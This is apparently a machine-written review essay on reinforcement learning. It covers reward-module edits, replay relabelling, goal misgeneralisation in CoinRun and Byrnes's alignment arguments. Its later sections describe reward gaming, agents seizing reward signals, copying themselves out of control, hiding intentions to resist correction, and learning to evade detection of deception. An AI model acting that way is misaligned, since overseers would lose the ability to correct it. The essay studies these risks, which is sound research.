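A larger memory reduces forgetting but keeps more outdated rewards. Wan and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a version of Dyna whose model and values are linear functions of features that few states share, so learning about one state barely affects predictions for others. This agent adapted almost perfectly in Mountain Car. A version with neural networks failed with every memory size they tried, and with longer training it forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

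### Two ways to keep the reward module accurate

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) changes which samples the agent deletes from its replay buffer, the store of past experience. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest sample when it is full, whereas this one drops the oldest sample in the new sample's neighbourhood. To decide which states are neighbours, the agent first explores at random and learns a distance measure that puts states close together if they are one action apart. In phase 2, new experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1 and leaves the rest of the buffer unchanged.

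PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. For these agents, the buffer keeps the old sequences but blanks out the outdated rewards, and the transitions can still train the model.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a Dyna agent with neural networks all adapted. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and kept its predictions elsewhere. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. DreamerV2 learned its values the same way as before, so this is good evidence that imagined trajectories can pass a corrected reward to values and behaviour. The task was fairly easy, though, because the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions and random exploration covered the environment.

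Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead gave the agent several reward heads, one for each region. The agent groups states by reward, and in every run it found three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When it detects rewards that no longer fit, it discards the stored samples for that region and retrains only that region's reward head, with the rest of the model frozen. It then continues to train its values on predictions from all the heads.

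These agents adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer and used about as much memory and time as unmodified agents. They also adapted when the rewards were noisy and the T1 zone became slippery. Grouping states by reward suits a test with only three reward levels but may be harder to apply where rewards vary continuously.

There seem to be no published LoCA results for EfficientZero, TD-MPC2 or Dreamer 4. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) still discusses LoCA mainly through the 2022 results, and notes that it tests only one narrow kind of change. The paper also cites evidence that DreamerV3 forgets earlier Atari games when its memory is limited, so forgetting is probably still a problem for newer agents.

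### Relabelling old experience

When an engineer edits the reward module, the problem differs from the one in LoCA. The module outputs the new reward immediately, but the agent's logged experience still contains the old reward, and the environment may keep giving it. Freezing the module prevents further training from changing the edit, but value targets that use logged rewards will change only if the engineer also relabels the log with the edited module's outputs.

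Agents that learn their rewards from human feedback face this problem because their reward modules keep changing. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a reward module on people's choices between pairs of short clips and relabelled all stored experience whenever the module changed. An influential earlier method trained the agent only on new experience, which takes far more data.

In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent started with low-quality data in which every reward was set to zero. On a simulated walking task, it performed worse if those zeros stayed in its memory than if they were relabelled with the reward module's outputs. Researchers still relabel the whole memory, for example in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), where a language model makes the comparisons.

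Relabelling takes little computation. A million stored steps require about 3,900 batches of 256, while an agent that makes one update per step would process a million batches while collecting them. Relabelling replaces only the rewards, so if the log also contains search values, as MuZero's does, the agent has to recompute those separately.

### Which training methods would pass on an edit?

The loss functions show how far an edit should spread under each method. Suppose that after an agent finishes phase 1, an engineer lowers the reward module's output at T1 from 4 to 1, then freezes the module where possible and continues to train the values on stored experience.

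If the value targets use logged rewards, the values stay the same, and a planner like MuZero's would behave inconsistently. Far from T1, the search would end at states that still have their old, high values, so the agent would head for T1. Once the agent was close enough for the search to reach T1, the search would find the edited reward of 1, and the agent might turn back. It could end up moving back and forth around the distance at which the search can first reach T1.

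Imagined trajectories use the edited reward directly. With λ = 0.95, a reward ten steps ahead enters the first λ-return with 63% of its usual discounted weight, because the rest of the target relies on value estimates that haven't changed yet. Further training corrects those estimates and spreads the change to states more than one trajectory length away from the reward. In DreamerV3, the additional loss on logged rewards would pull the values back towards the old reward unless the engineer relabelled the log.

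Imagined trajectories can also work with an entirely new reward. Plan2Explore, which Meinert and colleagues describe, learns a world model without any task reward, then trains policies in imagination for whatever reward the researchers choose, with little or no further experience.

Behaviour may still change less than the values. Hafner and colleagues keep a frozen copy of Dreamer 4's original policy as a guide while they train the new one. If the recorded players mostly went to T1, this copy could hold the agent back from switching to T2.

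The direct self-consistency loss also passes the edited reward on to the values, but it may make part of the correction by changing the transition model instead. The reverse loss would push the reward module back towards 4 if the module were not frozen.

Editing EfficientZero's value prefix at one step, along with the later outputs in the same five-step block, affects only the search paths that reach that step. New searches then carry the change into some of the value targets. This happens more directly in EfficientZero V2, because its value targets for most older data contain no logged rewards.

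For language models, the edited reward model scores newly written answers, so with λ = 1 the new score enters every value target immediately. If one network supplies both the reward and the values, as in Nikulkov's method, the engineer can't change one without changing the other. Lowering the final score for some answers also shifts the values of unfinished answers, but not necessarily by the right amount, so the network needs further training.

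The table summarises these derivations, which nobody seems to have tested by experiment.

| How the agent learns values | Does the edit reach them? | Main condition or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged rewards | No | The engineer must relabel the log |
| Imagined trajectories | Yes, further back with more training | The model must predict the way to the edited state |
| Direct self-consistency loss | Yes | It may distort the transition model, and logged rewards work against it |
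| Search with a value prefix | Partly, along paths that reach the edit | All later outputs in the block must change |
| New episodes scored by the module | Yes | The policy must still reach the edited state |
| One network for reward and value | Yes, but not in a controlled way | Neither can change alone |

### Values that change at once

*Successor features* let an edit reach every value without further training. The agent describes each step by a list of features φ, such as "reached T1" and "reached T2", and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. For each state and action, the agent learns ψ, the expected discounted sum of future features under its policy. The value is then

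Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Changing the weight for T1 from 4 to 1 immediately changes every value that depends on T1. *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) tested this in a maze by changing a distant reward after training. The model had to adjust only the weights w to make the value at the starting point correct again.

However, these values are correct only for the old policy, which leads to T1 from almost everywhere after phase 1 of LoCA. If the agent takes a first step towards T2 and then follows the old policy, it still ends at T1. The edit therefore divides the values of both directions by four and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent keeps going to T1 even though its values reflect the edit exactly.

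*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that when the reward changed, performance dropped much less with successor features than with a standard method. But when the agent made 30% of its moves at random throughout training, it learned the best policy for the first reward and then failed to adapt, keeping that policy through all later changes.

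An agent can reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If one of those policies leads to T2, the agent will switch. Meinert and colleagues point out that this method's guarantees require every future reward to be a weighted sum of the same features.

### Direct edits to a learned reward

Alver and colleagues came close to a direct edit when they changed one reward head and let the values follow, but that head learned its new reward from the environment. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, edit a learned reward directly. Their reward module learns from demonstrations and gives high rewards to states that resemble them. To discourage some behaviour, they add *patches* that lower the reward around chosen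 states:

new reward = old reward − λS

Here λ sets the strength of the patches, and S, which is at most 1, measures how close the current state is to them. The result can't fall below zero. Each patch has a bandwidth, which sets its width. The effect of a single patch falls to 61% at a distance of one bandwidth and to 14% at two. Distance is measured between the module's internal representations of states, so a patch can also affect states that look different to a person. Before accepting a patch, the method checks that it doesn't lower the reward for demonstrated behaviour that should stay.

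In one experiment, eight simulated four-legged robots moved through shared corridors, and the patches lowered a robot's reward when it got too close to another. Collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. But strong patches could make the task harder to learn. When the patches for a keep-to-one-side rule were strong enough for 96% compliance, no training run reached a 50% success rate.

The edits had less effect when the environment also gave its own reward. In a task where a simulated ant earned points for moving forward, patches against unsafe movement only reduced the share of violations from 88.4% to 80.2%, while the average return rose from 2.89 to 5.22. The ant could still earn the environment's reward while breaking the rules. These runs covered only about half of the planned training.

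Malomgré and Simoens trained policies on the patched reward, so their results show that behaviour can follow an edit made before training, but not whether values an agent has already learned would follow one. No published experiment seems to have tested this, but a simple version of LoCA could. Researchers could train an agent in phase 1, edit only the reward module's output at T1, and continue training the values without new experience. They could then check the values and the agent's choice of goal from starting points across the environment.

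## Do values that match the reward in training match it in new situations, and should they?

Suppose every level of a video game ends with a coin in front of a wall, and touching the coin earns a reward of 10. A simplified value head adds two contributions, one for a coin just ahead and one for a wall just ahead. In training the coin and the wall always appear together, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two contributions. All three value heads in this table fit the training levels perfectly.

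| Coin's contribution | Wall's contribution | Output in training | Output for a coin alone | Output for a wall alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Better value targets can't determine which of the three outputs the value head learns, because complete returns, one-step targets and recomputed targets all correct the value head's output in the training states, where the three are identical. In the corridor example, the data lacked a step that would have exposed the error, but this problem can occur even if the agent has visited every state of every training level many times.

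The choice then depends on the network and the training algorithm. If the wall's feature is three times as strong as the coin's because the wall fills more of the image, gradient descent from zero weights assigns 9 of the 10 points to the wall and 1 to the coin. The value head would then assign a much higher value to a wall alone than to a coin alone.

### What the critic learned in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural networks in a situation like this. In the game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, so each had a policy and a critic. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally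 ignored it and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward was correct throughout. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic separately by comparing its outputs for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

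The policy had learned to move right, even past the end wall that the critic had learned to value. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the critic's output peaked just before it, where the coin used to be. A policy that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

PPO uses the critic only during training, and afterwards the policy chooses actions without it. Langosco and colleagues therefore warn that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. A MuZero-style planner uses its value head to choose every move, so with this critic as its value head, it would probably have stayed at the wall.

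These agents had no reward module, but a module trained on the same levels, where the coin and the wall appear together, might learn to reward reaching the wall. The agent's values could then match the module's reward in every new level, and the agent would pass the new-situations test while still ignoring the coin.

### Which feature wins

It is hard to predict which feature a network will pick up. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

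Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then let each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, yet their choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young fitted one score per object to some of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, they could use these scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often.

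Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new ones. For example, an agent that trained on a red cross and then a black cross would value black less than if the first goal had been a red ring. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

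When someone corrects a reward and resumes training, the old preference may survive wherever the new training doesn't test it, even if the agent now does well on the corrected task. Brown and Young measured only choices, though, so their results don't show whether the preferences persisted in the critic, the policy or both.

### How to widen coverage

Training on new episodes isn't enough by itself. PPO already trains on new episodes from the current policy, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end.

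A little variation of the right kind in training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in new levels. How much variation an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near one corner, agents relied on the cheese's location until it could appear in quite a large region.

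Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved when such levels are too rare to guarantee the right goal. They contrast a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where it usually lies. Returns range from 0 to 1, α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can be costly, and ε is how far training may fall short of the best average return. If

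α ≤ ε

then a policy that pursues only the proxy can be good enough for training to accept. Suppose the goals conflict in 1% of training levels and training gets within 0.01 of the best average. An agent that always goes to the corner would qualify. If the goals conflict in 90% of levels after training, and each conflict costs more than 0.5, its average loss would exceed 0.45. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

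Their remedy is to let an adversary choose training levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on them. With a perfect adversary, a policy that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. Agents trained with practical versions of this method still misgeneralised in some cases, but less than agents trained on randomly drawn levels.

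A world model could supply the unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues list world models among the possible sources. However, a world model trained only on levels with coins at the end will tend to place them there, so someone would have to start the imagined trajectories from altered states. The reward module would still provide the rewards on those trajectories, so training on them can teach the value head only what the module has already learned about reward.

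### Where the reward module becomes unreliable

The adversarial method assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. With a learned reward module, the adversary could make this problem worse. If the module wrongly gives a high reward for something in an unusual level, an agent that doesn't pursue that thing has high regret as measured by the module. The adversary would then select that level, and training would teach the agent to exploit the mistake.

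Choosing between reward functions that agree in training requires extra information, and a reward module is a convenient place to add it. An engineer could label an image of a coin in the middle of a level with a reward of 10 and an image of a bare wall with 0, without running a complete episode. In *CoinRun*, an agent called ACE trains on the original levels and on new levels whose rewards it doesn't see. It produces two candidate reward functions that agree on the original levels, and a person picks the right one by looking at example images.

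How the module generalises also affects which values last. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack* (2025). An inborn reward circuit may detect a big spider in view, but not one that is nearby and out of sight. At first, learned fear may spread from the visible spider to the hidden one. But if looking away brings no further penalty, learning gradually removes the fear of hidden spiders. The fear lasts only if the system that produces the reward also generalises to them. Likewise, if an agent's values keep training on a reward module, the value head will lose even a sensible generalisation wherever training covers the case and the module's reward contradicts it.

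### Where preferences are stored

Byrnes treats the reward function and the learned value function as separate, both in AI and in the brain. In *The "Long-Term Predictor", and TD Learning* (revised 2024), he proposes that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the ground truth, while other parts of the brain learn to predict it. The inborn circuits usually adopt the prediction, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". When direct evidence is available, they switch to "override mode" and replace the prediction.

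Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater feels the pleasure of warmth only after putting it on, so the predicted pleasure has to keep them going during the climb. If nothing changes and no override comes, the prediction is its own target, so its error is zero and nothing corrects it. Bootstrapping has the same weakness. But the Bellman equation adds the reward to the estimate of what follows, whereas Byrnes thinks an override in the brain mostly replaces the estimate.

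In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), he argues that an agent judges a plan by its learned values before acting and receives the reward only afterwards. Usually the reward can correct the values for next time, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself out of its developers' control or rewritten its own reward function. The value function also has the least experience to draw on when a plan is novel.

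*Human Preferences as RL Critic Values* (Herd, 2023) locates human preferences mainly in a critic. Herd suggests that if an AI had such a critic, engineers could prompt the system to think about helping people and then raise the value the critic gives to the active concepts. He admits that engineers would still have to identify those concepts correctly and keep their meaning from shifting later.

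A reader objected that most people don't want to take heroin, even though the brain's reward circuitry would respond strongly to it. The reader argued that this preference comes from a person's history and is stored in the actor, the part that chooses actions, so someone who examined only the reward circuitry would miss it. Herd replied that people imagine addiction and withdrawal, and that the critic gives those outcomes a very low value.

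Two situations could explain why people refuse heroin. Suppose heroin gives a reward of 10 now and −1 at every later step. At γ = 0.99 the later steps add up to −99, so the return is −89, and a person whose values correctly predict the return would refuse. But suppose the reward circuitry would rate a life on heroin highly even in the long run. Then people refuse because they have never tried it, so the reward has never updated their values. Byrnes uses addictive drugs as an example of this second situation, and notes that some people take medication that blocks the drug's reward. Nobody can measure a person's reward function well enough to tell which explanation is right, so the example can't settle how closely an AI's values should follow its reward module.

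### The case for close coupling

If values follow the module everywhere, people can learn or change what the agent will pursue by inspecting or editing the module alone. Byrnes, who is wary of close coupling, concedes in *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025) that people can at least look at a reward maximiser's reward function and think through which strategies it would favour, although they may not foresee strategies that depend on future technology. If training leaves the values only partly fitted to the reward, the result may depend on the order of training, the network's biases or even the random seed. Brown and Young's order effects are direct evidence for this concern, at least in small mazes.

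A commenter on *Reward Function Design* pointed out that some proposals for making an AI accept shutdown also require an agent that really maximises its reward. Byrnes asked in reply why anyone who could write down the right motivation perfectly would still need reinforcement learning, when they could put that motivation directly into the planner. MuZero-style agents would still need it because their planner relies on a learned estimate of the value of what lies beyond its search, and that estimate can generalise wrongly even if the reward is perfect.

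### The case against it

Close coupling also passes every mistake in the reward module on to the learned values. Byrnes discusses a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton in which a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the agent's reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Li and colleagues' language model did something similar when it exploited its value model's bias towards short answers.

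More training data may strengthen the wrong preference. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a hypothetical chatbot whose critic learns from human approval. The critic could learn to value either honest answers or answers that match what the user already believes. When a user mistakenly rejects a true answer, only the second preference predicts the reward. Unlike in CoinRun, the data distinguish the two preferences, but they favour the one the designer doesn't want. The post still counts a separate critic as an advantage because it gives the agent's goals a definite location.

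Byrnes describes a further dilemma in *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised 2026). If the learned values predicted reward perfectly, the agent would rate a plan to seize control of the reward signal very highly. If they didn't, they would be misaligned with the reward by definition. He concludes that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the values closer to the ones they intended. By that standard, an update that reduces the value error can be harmful.

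A defender of close coupling can answer that engineers should watch for such behaviour, correct the reward module and retrain. Byrnes agrees that this works well today, but he expects it to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding their intentions. Loosening the coupling doesn't remove this danger, since he also expects capable agents to protect whatever values they already have. An agent with misgeneralised values could resist correction just as one that games its reward could.

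### Stopping some updates

If values that fit the reward too closely lead to gaming, designers could stop training them before that point. Byrnes doubts that simply stopping early would work, because the agent may learn the unwanted preference first. For example, it might learn to avoid getting caught deceiving people before it learns to avoid deceiving them, since other people's reactions are easier to observe.

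He finds selective updates more promising and thinks human compassion may work this way. In his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and stops updating that part of the system when they are absent. A person can therefore keep caring about distant strangers even though harming them would bring no immediate penalty. An artificial version might train values on the module's output only where the module is reliable, but the designer would need to know where it is reliable.

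If values no longer update, a concept such as "human flourishing" might fit familiar cases well but become ambiguous once new technology creates options nobody had considered. Byrnes expects serious mistakes in such cases, though he admits he has no crisp argument for how bad they would be. One commenter was more optimistic, arguing that language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, and that people's views on slavery changed through culture and reasoning as well as inborn rewards. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that language models' training data contain so much science fiction that they often already cover unusual scenarios. Good answers about those scenarios therefore don't show how the models would judge something truly new.
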